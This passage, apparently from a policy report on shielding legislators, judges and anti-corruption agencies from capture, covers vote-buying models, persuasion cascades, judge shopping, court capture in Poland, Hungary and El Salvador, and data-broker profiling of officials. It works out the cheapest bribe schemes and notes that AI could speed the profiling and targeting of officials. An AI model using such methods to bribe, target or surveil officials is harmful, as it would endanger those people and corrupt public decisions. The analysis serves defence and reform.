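Real legislators break some of these assumptions, and any of them could also report the offer to the police. Dal Bó doubted that a buyer could always explain such an intricate offer quickly and safely. AI might reduce that difficulty, because a system could explain the offer to each legislator and answer questions in private. But it would not make the promise of payment more believable. A government with jobs and contracts to give away can make a believable promise more easily than an anonymous sender can.

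### Cheap capture with simpler bribes

In *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) assume that a vote buyer can only offer a member a fixed sum for voting yes, regardless of how others vote, and that members don't know how strongly their colleagues object. In the opening example, each of three members would suffer a loss if the proposal passed. The size of each loss is known only to that member and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer wants to be certain of two votes, even if the members respond in whatever stable way is worst for her.

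If she bribes only two members, each knows that the proposal fails without both of them. She has to pay each one the highest possible cost, 1, so she spends 2 in total.

If she bribes all three, each has less reason to hold out, because the proposal may pass anyway. Suppose every member votes yes when their own cost is below some cutoff *v*. One member's vote then decides the outcome only if exactly one of the other two votes yes, which happens with probability 2*v*(1 − *v*). A member whose cost is exactly *v* therefore expects to lose *v* × 2*v*(1 − *v*) by voting yes. This loss peaks at 8/27, when *v* is 2/3. A bribe slightly above 8/27 exceeds the expected loss at any such cutoff, so all three vote yes. The three bribes total just over 8/9, less than half the price of bribing two.

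Larger bodies give little extra protection against this method, since tripling the size from three members to nine raises the buyer's cost by less than half. By the same formula, the total cost for nine members with five votes needed is about 1.3, whereas bribing just five of them would cost 5.

Louis-Sidois and Musolff also found that the cheapest plan is to bribe at least about one and a half times as many members as the buyer needs, or all of them if the body is too small for that. The number rises as members' possible costs become more spread out. When costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, as in these examples, the buyer does best to bribe everyone, however large the body is. A lopsided vote therefore doesn't prove that members decided freely. But each extra bribe creates another potential witness, a risk that the model leaves out.

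### Defences against vote buying

Both methods exploit members' belief that their own votes probably don't matter. Requiring unanimity removes that belief, because every yes vote is then necessary. It raises the developer's cost from three cents to about $30,000 in the neighbours' case, and the buyer's cost from 1.3 to 9 in the nine-member example. But it also lets any one captured member block everything, so a legislature that needed unanimity to end a state of emergency would be very easy to paralyse.

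Dal Bó considered a compromise in which members may vote to switch to unanimity after hearing the offers. If any single member can insist on the switch, the developer again has to pay about $30,000, but every member effectively has a veto. If the switch needs everyone's consent, the developer can pay one member $10,000 to block it.

Another defence is to hold members accountable for their individual votes. A legislator who might lose the next election over a yes vote will want compensation for that risk, whether or not the vote decides the outcome. Members can also protect one another through agreements they can enforce. Dal Bó suggested that disciplined political parties enforce such agreements, since a party can punish a member who breaks ranks. But the same discipline would help a party leader who had already been captured to control members' votes.

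Secret voting stops the buyer from checking who kept their side of the bargain, so the developer can no longer pay only for pivotal votes. She has to pay for the outcome instead, which costs about $20,000. But secrecy also prevents voters from holding individual legislators to account. Dal Bó's model shows when each consideration matters more. In these examples, passing the measure costs each of three members $10,000, and losing office would cost each of them a further sum:

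| Cost of losing office | Cost of buying a public vote | Cost of buying a secret vote |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| $30,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |

In his model of vote buying, Dal Bó assumed that voters punish only the members who voted yes if the vote is public, and all members if it is secret. When losing office matters little to members, the buyer has to pay more under secrecy. When it matters a lot, the buyer pays the same either way, but public voting lets voters remove corrupt members and keep honest ones. Dal Bó concluded that secrecy suits general elections, where voters answer to nobody, while public votes can suit legislatures.

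He also warned that public voting protects a legislature only if constituents can recognise a bad vote, so a campaign that misleads them could make them press their representatives to vote the wrong way. He added that a government can promise projects to whole districts instead of paying their representatives. Voters may then forgive a bad vote in exchange for a new road, and public voting no longer raises the government's costs.

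### Persuading a few members to sway the rest

A sponsor who wants a group to approve a proposal may not need to bribe anyone if some members trust others. *Consensus building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) models a sponsor who chooses which members receive detailed evidence about the proposal. Reading the evidence takes effort, and members can read it and then decide, approve without reading it, or refuse. In a *persuasion cascade*, the sponsor convinces one member, whose approval then persuades others.

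In a simple example, a proposal passes only if both members of a committee, Anna and Ben, agree to it. Each would gain 1 from a good proposal and lose 1 from a bad one, and reading the evidence lowers a member's payoff by 0.1. Anna thinks the proposal has a 60 percent chance of benefiting her, and Ben thinks it has a 40 percent chance of benefiting him. Anything good for Ben is also good for Anna.

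Ben would not approve the proposal without evidence. If he read it himself, he would approve with probability 0.4. Suppose the sponsor gives it to Anna instead. If she reads it and approves, the chance that the proposal is good for Ben rises to 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 67 percent, and he approves without reading it. The sponsor's chance of success is now 0.6.

Anna is useful to the sponsor because she is open to the proposal without being committed to it. If she were 95 percent sure of benefiting, she would approve the proposal without reading it, and Ben would learn nothing from her approval. Caillaud and Tirole summarised this as "too strong a support is no useful support". An attacker would therefore look for a respected moderate, such as a judge known for careful work or a legislator whom both parties consult on defence. Voting records and speeches can help identify such people, and AI makes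 those sources quicker to search.

For the cascade to work, members must also have similar interests. If knowing that a proposal suits Anna doesn't help Ben judge whether it suits him, he will have to read the evidence himself. Like-minded groups are easier to sway, which is a reason to include members with different backgrounds and loyalties on bodies that can authorise emergency powers.

Relying on a colleague who has studied the question is common and often sensible. In the model, the evidence is genuine. Members generally do not gain by blocking the sponsor's access to them, and would often prefer more information than the sponsor gives. This reliance is riskier if the evidence is false, because Ben's approval then repeats Anna's mistake but looks like a second opinion. Requiring at least two members to examine the key documents separately would make this less likely and still let outsiders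 submit evidence.

### Random case assignment

Under *random case assignment*, a court chooses the judge for each new case by lot from those eligible to hear it. *Random Case Assignment*, an extract from a legal text, reports that US courts make hundreds of thousands of these draws a year. Until the draw, litigants do not know which judge will decide their case, so an attacker cannot be sure whom to target.

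If a court assigns each case at random to one of 20 judges, an attacker who has captured two of them has a 10 percent chance of getting one in a given case. Appeals are harder to influence because the attacker needs a majority of the panel. If a court draws panels of three at random from 12 judges and the attacker has captured three, 28 of the 220 possible panels, or about 13 percent, have a captured majority, compared with a 25 percent chance of drawing a captured judge if one judge decided the appeal alone.

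AI somewhat weakens the protection that random case assignment provides, because profiling 20 judges may cost little more than profiling one. Each additional judge still takes about as much money or effort to bribe or befriend as the first. Random assignment does not protect against influence that reaches much of a court at once, such as the economics courses for federal judges.

Whether cases are assigned randomly also depends on local rules. Many US federal districts split their territory into divisions, and Bloomberg Law's *Judge Shopping Will Only Get Easier Without Rule Changes* cites a 2018 count of at least 81 divisions, across 30 districts, with only one or two judges. A litigant who files in one of these divisions can more or less choose the judge. Ganglmair, Helmers and Love (2024), in *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?*, studied a Texas district where litigants could select one judge,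 Alan Albright, almost at will until the court introduced random assignment.

In 2024, the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, recommended wider use of random case assignment. According to Talking Points Memo, the chief judge of the Northern District of Texas declined to change that court's assignment system, citing a consensus among its judges.

Some case assignments that courts describe as random are predictable. Only one US bankruptcy court had told earlier researchers that it assigned judges non-randomly (Oxford Law Blogs, 2022). But according to the Kelley School of Business, Kristoph Kleiner examined corporate bankruptcies filed from 2010 to 2020 and found that assignments were predictable and that sophisticated lawyers and investors routinely exploited this.

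*Manipulating Random Assignment* examines consumer bankruptcy cases, in which courts also randomly assign the trustee who audits the debtor's finances. The study covered three large jurisdictions and found that random assignment was failing in Chicago and New York because lawyers timed their filings to influence it.

These cases show that repeat players can learn how a lottery works and adapt to it. Software that searches years of filing times and assignments could find similar patterns elsewhere. Courts can search their own records the same way and change the procedure if they find one.

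The Ethics and Public Policy Center's *A Curious Panel Selection Procedure* cites research by Adam Chilton and Marin Levy that found significant departures from randomness in several federal appeal courts. These departures do not prove manipulation, since judges' schedules and workloads also affect who is available. The centre, a conservative advocacy group, pointed to a weakness in the Ninth Circuit, which did not separate choosing judges for panels from assigning cases to those panels. One dishonest employee could then match a case to the judges. Splitting the two tasks between different staff applies a two-person rule to the lottery, but that does not help if the government controls the people who allocate cases, as happened in Poland and Hungary.

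### What an attacker can do after the draw

Random assignment protects against targeted influence only until the court names the judge. After that, an attacker has one target and possibly months to try to influence them, and the judge depends on the same contact and recusal rules as any other judge. An attacker who dislikes the assignment can also try to provoke a recusal to get the case reassigned.

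Litigants can try to get a different judge by withdrawing a case and filing it again. If a tenth of a court's judges would favour them and each filing gets a new random assignment, ten filings give a 65 percent chance of drawing one of those judges at least once. AI makes drafting another complaint cheaper, though each one still needs a plaintiff with standing to sue.

In Alabama, lawyers dropped two lawsuits against a ban on gender-affirming care for minors after the cases were assigned to Judge Liles Burke. He later publicly reprimanded three of them for trying to get a more sympathetic judge (ABA Journal, *Federal judge sanctions 3 LGBTQ rights lawyers for 'malignant practice'*). A three-judge panel had already condemned the tactic in its *Final Report of Inquiry* (2023), calling interference with case assignment a threat to the orderly administration of justice.

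The law is less settled than it appears from those rulings. *Law Profs Urge 11th Circ. To Toss Judge-Shopping Sanctions* (Arnold, 2025) reports that seven law professors argued that federal law does not forbid judge shopping and that the sanctions could deter lawyers from taking unpaid cases. *Attys Rip Judge-Shopping Sanctions As Bid To 'Rewrite' Rules* (Maher, 2026) reports that two of the lawyers were still asking an appeal court to overturn the sanctions in January 2026. A court can avoid much of the dispute by sending any refiled case back to the judge who first drew it, which removes the incentive to shop for a judge without punishing anyone.

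An appeal court can also shorten the time for targeting by announcing a panel's members only a few days before the hearing. The parties would then have less time to check the judges' shareholdings and family ties, so the court would need to run those checks itself before publishing the names. A trial judge cannot stay anonymous this way, because he or she has to rule on motions from the first week.

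## Independent courts and anti-corruption agencies under hostile governments

A lottery for assigning cases protects judges only as long as the government does not control the people who run it. Judges have *formal independence* when the law grants it, and *actual independence* when they can rule against the government without losing their posts, pay or cases. The two can differ widely. For example, a constitution may promise judges secure tenure while a minister decides which of them to promote.

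A government that wants compliant courts has six main levers:

| Lever | How a government uses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Chooses the judges, or the body that nominates them | Poland gave politicians control of its judicial council in 2017–18 |
| Tenure | Ends terms early or lowers the retirement age | Hungary lowered judges' retirement age from 70 to 62 in 2012 |
| Discipline | Suspends judges or cuts their pay | Poland suspended Judge Igor Tuleya for two years |
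| Budget | Decides pay and staffing | Hungarian judges have no automatic pay rise to match inflation |
| Jurisdiction | Takes subjects or cases away from the courts | Hungary ordered courts in February 2026 to drop pending cases about a levy |
| Case allocation | Influences which judge hears a sensitive case | In 2012 the head of Hungary's judicial office could move cases between courts |

*Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (Melton and Ginsburg, 2014) compares six constitutional protections, such as secure salaries and limits on dismissal, with a measure of actual judicial independence across many countries and years. Only the rules on selecting and removing judges were associated with more independence in practice, and those rules worked in combination. The study cannot rule out that governments already willing to tolerate independent judges also write better rules. But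 its result fits what happened in Poland and Hungary, where new governments first targeted judges' appointments and tenure.

### Poland from 2015

In October 2015 Poland's outgoing parliament elected five judges to the 15-member Constitutional Tribunal, which can strike down laws. Two of the five seats were not yet vacant and were the next parliament's to fill. The Law and Justice party (PiS) won the parliamentary election that month. President Andrzej Duda, its ally, refused to swear in any of the five and instead swore in five judges chosen by the new parliament. The tribunal ruled that three of the October judges had been validly elected, but Duda still did not swear them in. The government then refused to publish a ruling against its law on how the tribunal worked. By the end of 2016 a judge chosen by PiS was running the tribunal.

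PiS next targeted the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges. Judges had chosen most of its members, but PiS gave that choice to parliament. Poland's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the council was "not an impartial and independent body" (Notes from Poland, *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges*, 2026). The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in 2021.

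PiS also created a Disciplinary Chamber within the Supreme Court and filled it through the new council. The chamber could lift judges' immunity from prosecution, suspend them and cut their pay. In November 2020 it suspended Tuleya, a prominent critic of the government, after prosecutors accused him of wrongly letting journalists hear a ruling that went against PiS.

European courts had more success against some of these measures than others. In 2018 Poland lowered the Supreme Court's retirement age from 70 to 65, which would have removed over a third of its judges. The EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the change, and the judges returned within months. The EU court ruled against the Disciplinary Chamber in July 2021 and imposed a fine of €1 million a day that October, but Poland didn't abolish the chamber until July 2022. Nobody reversed the appointments to the Constitutional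 Tribunal, perhaps because the appointees were already sitting and could rule on challenges to their own status.

### Why Poland's courts have been hard to repair

PiS lost power in December 2023, but the new prime minister, Donald Tusk, lacked the votes in parliament to override a presidential veto. President Duda obstructed Tusk's judicial reforms, and so has his successor, Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS backed in the 2025 election.

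At the end of November 2026, Nawrocki vetoed a bill to settle the status of about 3,000 judges whom the reconstituted council had nominated. Notes from Poland reports that he accused the government of dividing judges "into better and worse" and of undermining the president's power to appoint them. He has a point about individual judges, many of whom took ordinary posts in lower courts when there was no lawful way to get one. But leaving them all in place rewards the party that broke the rules. Their rulings are also a problem, because people have divorced, inherited property and gone to prison because of them.

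The dispute over the Constitutional Tribunal is even more bitter. Parliament elected new judges to it in 2026, and Nawrocki refused to swear in several of them. Népszava's *Karol Nawrocki tovább blokkolja a lengyel alkotmánybíróság új tagjainak hivatalba lépését* (2026) describes the case of Maciej Berek, a former minister in Tusk's government. Nawrocki set no date for Berek's oath and asked for documents about his legal experience. Choosing a recent minister for the Tribunal makes it harder for Tusk to argue that he is taking politics out of the courts.

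In September, prosecutors charged tribunal officials with keeping the new judges out of the building, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court officials charged with preventing entry of new judges* (2026). On 30 October, a group of the new judges entered the building during riots outside. One of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, suspended the tribunal's president and vice-president for 30 days for obstructing its work. *The Oath "Towards" the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice* (Jaraczewski, 2026) describes the oath as a largely ceremonial act that completes a judge's election. If so, Nawrocki is using a ceremony as a veto, as Duda did in 2015. The European Commission backed parliament's right to appoint the judges, according to Euronews' *EU Commission* (2026).

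### Hungary from 2010

Hungary's government had more power than Poland's because Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to rewrite the constitution. Fidesz changed the nomination rules so that it could choose constitutional judges on its own, enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15, and stopped the court from reviewing most budget and tax laws.

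Fidesz also cut short the term of the Supreme Court's president, András Baka, who had criticised its judicial reforms. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Hungary had violated his rights to free expression and to a court, but he did not get the post back. The lower retirement age forced out more than 200 other judges. The EU's Court of Justice found it discriminatory in November 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the senior posts, and many of the judges took compensation instead of returning.

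EU funding later gave outsiders some leverage. In 2022 EU governments suspended part of Hungary's funding over corruption and the rule of law. Hungary responded in 2023 by giving its National Judicial Council, most of whose members are elected by judges, a binding say over many appointments and transfers. The European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026) records that the council used these powers to reject two decisions to cancel competitions for judicial posts and to stop the courts' administrator from transferring several judges.

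Other reforms were hollow. Amnesty International Hungary (2025) concluded that the government treated the EU's conditions as a "ticking-the-box" exercise at best. In a survey cited by the European Commission, 30 percent of Hungarian judges thought that someone had broken the case allocation rules in the previous three years to influence the outcome of particular cases. That figure measures suspicion, not proven manipulation, but judges are better placed than most people to notice when the rules are broken.

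In February 2026 Orbán's government issued an emergency decree requiring courts to drop pending cases about a "solidarity levy" on local governments. The judicial council challenged the decree. The Constitutional Court, whose judges Fidesz had chosen, struck down the relevant parts on 6 May, three and a half weeks after Fidesz lost the election. The court may have acted more independently as Fidesz weakened, but the timing may also be coincidence, since the court needed time to consider the case.

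### Hungary since the April 2026 election

Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won the election of 12 April 2026. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, pointed out that the party won 70 percent of the seats with 54 percent of the vote, almost the same bonus that Fidesz received in 2022. Tisza could therefore change the constitution alone, as Fidesz had.

It did so on 13 July by 139 votes to six, with Fidesz boycotting the vote. The amendment removed President Tamás Sulyok, whom Magyar accused of failing to guard the constitution. According to OSW's *Magyar’s first 100 days in office* (2026), a commentary from a Warsaw research institute, it also restored several rules for the Constitutional Court that had applied before 2012:

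| | Fidesz, from 2010 | Tisza, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' terms | Lengthened from nine years to 12 | Back to nine |
| Age limit of 70 | Abolished | Restored |
| Who chooses the court's president | Parliament | The judges |
| Review of budget and tax laws | Mostly removed | Restored |
| Immediate effect on membership | Four extra seats to fill | Four judges lost their seats |

Fidesz put the last figure at five, in a document described in *A Fidesz-frakció a Velencei Bizottság delegációjával találkozott Budapesten* (Ancsy, 2026). The judges who left included the court's president, Péter Polt. Tisza then nominated Baka, the judge Orbán had removed, for president of Hungary.

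Polt had argued in June that constitutional judges must be irremovable to be independent (Sereg, *Polt Péter*, 2026). Human Rights Watch objected in *Hungary* (2026) that the plans to remove him and Sulyok lacked due process safeguards. Both objections apply whoever is in power, and a future two-thirds majority could cite Magyar's amendment as a precedent. Supporters replied that officials chosen by Fidesz could otherwise have paralysed an elected government. In *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (2026), Jaraczewski called the removals perilous but necessary.

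Most of the changes to the court restored old general rules, which is easier to defend than writing new ones to fit particular people. Tisza's conduct afterwards is harder to defend. HRT's *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda* (2026) reported that on 27 July parliament elected a constitutional judge through a fast-track procedure that critics compared with Orbán's methods. It elected five more on 15 September, according to Euronews' *Öt új alkotmánybírót választott kedden az Országgyűlés* (2026). Those six are two short of a majority on the 15-member court.

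The EU has mostly rewarded the new government. In October it ended the funding restrictions it had imposed over corruption, which freed €4.2 billion (Euronews, *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn*, 2026). In November the European Commission found that Hungary had met all but one of the conditions for a further €10 billion (Euronews, *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law*, 2026). The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, postponed its opinion on the amendment and was due to consider it on 11–12 December (Sereg, *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*, 2026).

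### El Salvador in 2021

El Salvador's government captured the country's highest court on 1 May 2021, the first day of a new legislature. Allies of President Nayib Bukele used their two-thirds majority to dismiss the attorney general and all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. They installed replacements within hours, and police escorted the new judges into the building. The old chamber declared its dismissal unconstitutional that night, but the ruling had no effect.

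In August the legislature ordered judges to retire at 60 or after 30 years of service, which affected about a third of the judiciary. In September the new chamber ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, although the constitution had long been understood to forbid it. He won that term in 2024. The EU could at least delay the governments of Poland and Hungary, both member states, through its courts and funding. No outside body had comparable power over El Salvador, and most voters supported Bukele.

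### What makes an anti-corruption agency independent

A hostile government can pressure anti-corruption agencies in most of the ways it can pressure courts. An agency that can investigate but not prosecute also depends on prosecutors to take up its cases and judges to hear them, so a government can make the agency ineffective by influencing those prosecutors or judges instead.

Hungary created its Integrity Authority in 2022 to satisfy the EU. According to the European Commission, the authority lacked access to databases it needed and sent only four cases to prosecutors in 2025. Orbán's government fully or partly accepted ten of the 42 recommendations in one of the authority's reports. The authority's president has since faced charges of abuse of office and forgery, and in June 2026 the head of the State Audit Office asked a court to remove him.

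An independent agency needs a head whom the government cannot choose or dismiss alone, its own investigators, a protected budget, the power to open a case without permission, and prosecutors who do not answer to the people under investigation. Few agencies have all of these:

| Agency | Who chooses its head | Who prosecutes |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, Independent Commission Against Corruption | Beijing, on the chief executive's nomination | Department of Justice |
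| Singapore, Corrupt Practices Investigation Bureau | The president, who may reject the government's candidate | Attorney-General |
| Indonesia, Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK) | Parliament, from a list the president submits | Its own prosecutors |
| Guatemala, International Commission against Impunity (CICIG) | The UN secretary-general | Guatemalan prosecutors, with CICIG's help |
| Ukraine, National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) | The cabinet, from candidates picked by a panel that includes foreign nominees | A separate anti-corruption prosecutor |

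### Agencies that answer to the top

Hong Kong and Singapore have two of the world's most admired anti-corruption agencies, though both report to the head of government. Hong Kong set up its commission in 1974, after a police chief superintendent under investigation fled to Britain. It kept the commission separate from the police so that the commission could investigate them. The commission's later targets included Rafael Hui, once the territory's second most senior official, who went to prison in 2014 for taking bribes.

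Singapore's anti-corruption bureau sits within the Prime Minister's Office, but the constitution lets it continue an investigation without the prime minister's consent if the president agrees. In 2023 the bureau arrested the transport minister, S. Iswaran. He pleaded guilty the following year to accepting gifts and obstructing justice and received a 12-month sentence.

Both agencies have had leaders who wanted them to work, so their records do not show what would happen under a leader who did not. Since 2021, Hong Kong's commission has also charged people with urging voters to cast blank ballots, after Beijing restricted who could stand in the city's elections. An efficient agency that answers to the executive can enforce a repressive law as readily as a bribery law.

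### Indonesia and Guatemala

Indonesia's anti-corruption commission, the KPK, began work in 2003 with its own prosecutors, the power to wiretap without a court order, and a special court for its cases. It won almost every case it brought in its first decade. In 2018 it secured a 15-year sentence for the former speaker of parliament, Setya Novanto. Legislators were among its most frequent targets, and in September 2019 they voted to restrict it.

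The new law placed the KPK within the executive branch, turned its staff into civil servants and required a supervisory board's permission for wiretaps and searches. Students held some of the largest protests in two decades, and several people died, but President Joko Widodo let the law stand. In 2021 the agency dismissed 57 employees who had failed a civics test introduced as part of their conversion to civil servants. The Constitutional Court struck down the permission requirement that year, but the agency had already changed in other ways.

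The number of sting operations in which the KPK, Indonesia's anti-corruption agency, caught officials taking bribes fell from 30 in 2018 to 21 in 2019 and seven in 2020. The pandemic must explain part of the drop, but in the following years the number stayed far below its earlier level. Indonesia's score on Transparency International's corruption index, where higher is better, fell from 40 in 2019 to 34 in 2022.

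Guatemala invited the UN to set up the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG) because it did not trust its own institutions to investigate criminal networks inside the state. Foreign donors paid for the commission, which started work in 2007. In 2015, its investigation of a customs fraud, together with months of protests, forced President Otto Pérez Molina to resign. CICIG said its work had led to about 400 convictions by the time it closed.

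The next president, Jimmy Morales, could not replace CICIG's head, Iván Velásquez, or cut its budget. After the commission began investigating Morales and his family, he declared Velásquez unwelcome in the country. The Constitutional Court blocked the expulsion, so Morales later barred Velásquez from returning from a trip abroad and let the commission's mandate expire in September 2019. Many of the Guatemalan prosecutors and judges who had worked on its cases then fled the country to avoid prosecution. Foreign appointment and funding had kept the government from taking control of the commission, but had not prevented its closure or protected the Guatemalans who remained after it closed.

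### Ukraine's nine days

Ukraine created the National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) and a specialised anti-corruption prosecutor's office in 2015, and a separate anti-corruption court in 2019, largely because foreign lenders insisted. On 21 July 2025 the domestic security service searched the homes of NABU employees, alleging among other things that Russia had infiltrated the bureau. The next day parliament voted to let the Prosecutor General, a political appointee, take cases away from NABU and direct the anti-corruption prosecutors. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed the law that evening.

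Thousands of people protested in Kyiv and other cities, the first large demonstrations against the government since Russia's full-scale invasion. EU officials warned that the law endangered Ukraine's bid for membership, and the country could not finance the war without European money. Zelensky proposed a new law within days. On 31 July parliament restored the agencies' independence by 331 votes to none. Many of the legislators who had passed the first law must therefore have voted to undo it.

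The reversal had practical effects. In November 2025 NABU exposed an alleged $100 million kickback scheme at the state nuclear power company. Two ministers lost their posts, and Zelensky's chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, resigned after investigators searched his home.

### Why some institutions survived

Indonesians protested too, so protest alone does not explain the difference. Ukraine's government also needed foreign money urgently, and the EU could say exactly which law had to be repealed. Poland partly fits this pattern. Large demonstrations in July 2017 led Duda to veto two judicial bills, but he signed revised versions five months later, after the demonstrations had ended. The daily fine and the freeze on EU funds lasted longer than the protests, and both continued even after Poland abolished the Disciplinary Chamber.

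Outside money works best when the government needs it soon and the condition is easy to check. It is easy to check whether parliament has repealed a law, but a government can claim to have made courts more independent after only superficial changes. Orbán's government went without billions of euros for years, and Hungary met most of the conditions only after voters replaced it. Funders can also release money too early. The EU gave Tusk's government access to up to €137 billion in early 2024 on the basis of a reform plan, and Poland has still not settled the status of the 3,000 judges.

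Dispersed appointment powers slow capture, since a party must win several offices to complete it, but they slow repair just as much. Poland's separately elected president has preserved much of what PiS built, whereas Hungary's single-chamber parliament let Fidesz capture the Constitutional Court quickly and then let Tisza change it in one vote. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?* (2026) nonetheless warns that even a supermajority may struggle to restore institutions after 16 years of capture.

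These eight places were chosen because their institutions are well known, and what happened in each has several possible explanations. Ukraine was at war, Bukele was very popular, and Singapore's bureau has never faced a hostile government. The cases offer hints about what helps, but they cannot show how much any one factor contributed.

### Replacing officials instead of persuading them

A government that can replace or discipline judges has less need to persuade them. In 2017, attackers threw acid in the face of Novel Baswedan, one of the KPK's best-known investigators, and he lost the sight in one eye. He returned to work, but in 2021 he was among the 57 employees who lost their jobs after the civics test.

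Governments with such powers still target individuals, often to make those powers easier to use. In 2019 Poland's deputy justice minister, Łukasz Piebiak, resigned after the news site Onet reported that he had helped organise an online smear campaign against judges who opposed the reforms. In Hungary, according to the European Commission, smear campaigns in late 2025 used leaked personal data against several judges. The presidents of their courts opened internal investigations into the judges and did not condemn the attacks.

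AI could make it easier for a government to punish independent judges and appoint loyal ones. Poland has roughly 10,000 judges, too many for a ministry to follow closely by hand. A language model could read all their published rulings, identify judges who tend to rule against the state, and search their old cases for missed deadlines or other grounds for discipline. It could also screen candidates for loyalty. None of this requires contacting a judge, so rules on private contact and recusal would not apply. A disciplinary body that the government does not appoint would help, as would a rule against punishing judges for the content of their rulings.

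A company or foreign state without these powers still has to influence people one at a time, but it may gain more by approaching someone who holds such a power than by approaching judges. Members of a judicial council can shape hundreds of appointments, and in Poland one president's refusal to hear their oath has kept elected judges from taking their seats for months. These people are gatekeepers too, but few of the rules that protect judges from private approaches apply to them.

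## Protecting officials' personal data

The smear campaigns against Hungarian judges used leaked personal data, but an attacker can often buy similar data legally from *data brokers*, companies that gather, combine and infer information about people to sell it. Laws that restrict this trade can hide where an official lives and some private habits, but not what the official does in public.

### How brokers build a profile

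*Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (Sherman, Barton and colleagues, 2023) reports that brokers copy public records, buy customer data from companies, and place tracking code in mobile apps. They then sell lists of people who share a trait, such as heavy coffee drinkers or first responders.

Much of the location data comes from advertising auctions. When someone opens a free app, it may send details about the phone, including its location, to dozens or even hundreds of companies that can bid to show an advertisement. Only one wins, but the losing bidders also receive the details, and some sell them.

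Each location record carries an *advertising ID*, a code that Google or Apple assigns to the phone. Anyone who sorts the records by ID can follow one phone from place to place. The records usually cluster at the owner's home and workplace, and a name on a doorbell or in a phone directory can identify the owner. AI makes it easier to do this for a whole legislature, because software can match the records to names and summarise the results.

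A purchased profile probably helps more with blackmail than with persuasion, because it can reveal private facts such as a debt or repeated visits to a clinic. An impersonator needs the names of colleagues and children to make a cloned voice believable, and someone planning violence may need only an address.

### What researchers and journalists obtained

Sherman and colleagues at Duke University contacted 12 US brokers about data on service members and bought data from three, paying $0.12 to $0.32 per person. One dataset covered 4,951 active-duty personnel in and around Washington and listed their home addresses, political affiliation, net worth, credit rating and religion. Another included 15 health conditions.

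The team also posed as a buyer in Asia, using a .asia web domain and an internet address in Singapore. All three brokers still sold them data. One dataset of 5,000 service members and veterans included information on their interest in gambling and cost about $600.

Brokers were inconsistent in checking buyers. Two refused to sell because the team had no website and was not a "verified" company. Another said it would have to verify the team's identity unless the team paid by wire transfer. The team did so, and the broker asked nothing further. Justin Sherman, who led the study, told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the results were "kind of the floor" of what a foreign government could do, because spies could also set up shell companies or steal the data. The study did not establish whether anyone had used the data for blackmail.

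In late 2025 the German news site netzpolitik.org and four partners published *Targeting the EU*, an investigation of phone locations in Belgium. They analysed about 278 million records, which brokers had given away as free samples:

| Site in Brussels | Phones found | Location records |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission headquarters | 264 | About 2,000 |
| European Parliament | 756 | About 5,800 |
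| NATO headquarters | 543 | 9,600 |

Some of these phones may have belonged to visitors, and brokers sometimes add fake IDs to make a dataset look larger. But the journalists identified the home addresses of five people who worked or had worked for the EU, three of them in senior positions. Two of the five confirmed that the data showed where they lived, worked and travelled.

European data protection law should prevent most of this trade. It generally requires informed consent for advertising tracking and limits the use of data to the purpose for which a company collected it. A person who accepts a weather app's privacy policy cannot know which brokers will hold the data. But regulators act mainly on complaints, and people rarely complain about companies they have never heard of. After the investigation, the Commission gave its staff new guidance on the tracking settings of their work and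 private phones. The guidance helps, but a Belgian journalist who already tried to avoid tracking still found his home and holiday in the data.

### The Minnesota shootings

On 14 June 2025 a gunman disguised as a police officer killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of Minnesota's House of Representatives, and her husband at their home. He also shot and wounded State Senator John Hoffman and his wife at theirs. According to a federal affidavit, investigators found notebooks belonging to the suspect, Vance Boelter, that named more than 45 officials and listed 11 websites that sell or give away people's addresses.

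The notebooks do not prove which site each address came from, and some legislators' addresses were also on official or campaign pages. North Dakota and New Mexico removed legislators' addresses from their official websites after the attack. Having a broker delete an address would have done little while a legislature still published it.

The search needed no AI. Hortman's killing showed how violence against one person can change a legislature's decisions. Minnesota's House had been evenly divided, and her death gave Republicans a one-seat majority until a special election in September. No evidence suggests that shifting the majority was the motive.

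### Laws that let people demand deletion

New Jersey passed Daniel's Law in 2020, after a disgruntled lawyer found the home address of Judge Esther Salas online, went there to kill her, shot dead her son Daniel Anderl and wounded her husband. The Third Circuit's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2025) describes how the law works:

1. A judge, prosecutor, police officer or child-protection investigator, serving or retired, sends a company written notice to stop disclosing a home address or unpublished phone number. Close relatives who live with them can do the same.
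2. The company has ten business days to comply. Keeping the address in a database available to others counts as disclosure, even if nobody searches for it.
3. If the company does not comply, the person can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal costs and a court order. Wilful or reckless violations can bring punitive damages.

People can also transfer their claims to someone else. About 19,000 have subscribed to Atlas Data Privacy, a company that helps them send notices, sues on their behalf and shares any damages. At the minimum rate, a broker that ignored one notice from each of them would owe $19 million. Pooling claims gives the law far more force than individual lawsuits would, but it also gives Atlas a financial reason to sue over minor failures.

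Congress passed the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act in 2022 to protect federal judges. California's Delete Act covers every resident of the state:

| | Daniel's Law | Daniel Anderl Act | California Delete Act |
|---|---|---|---|
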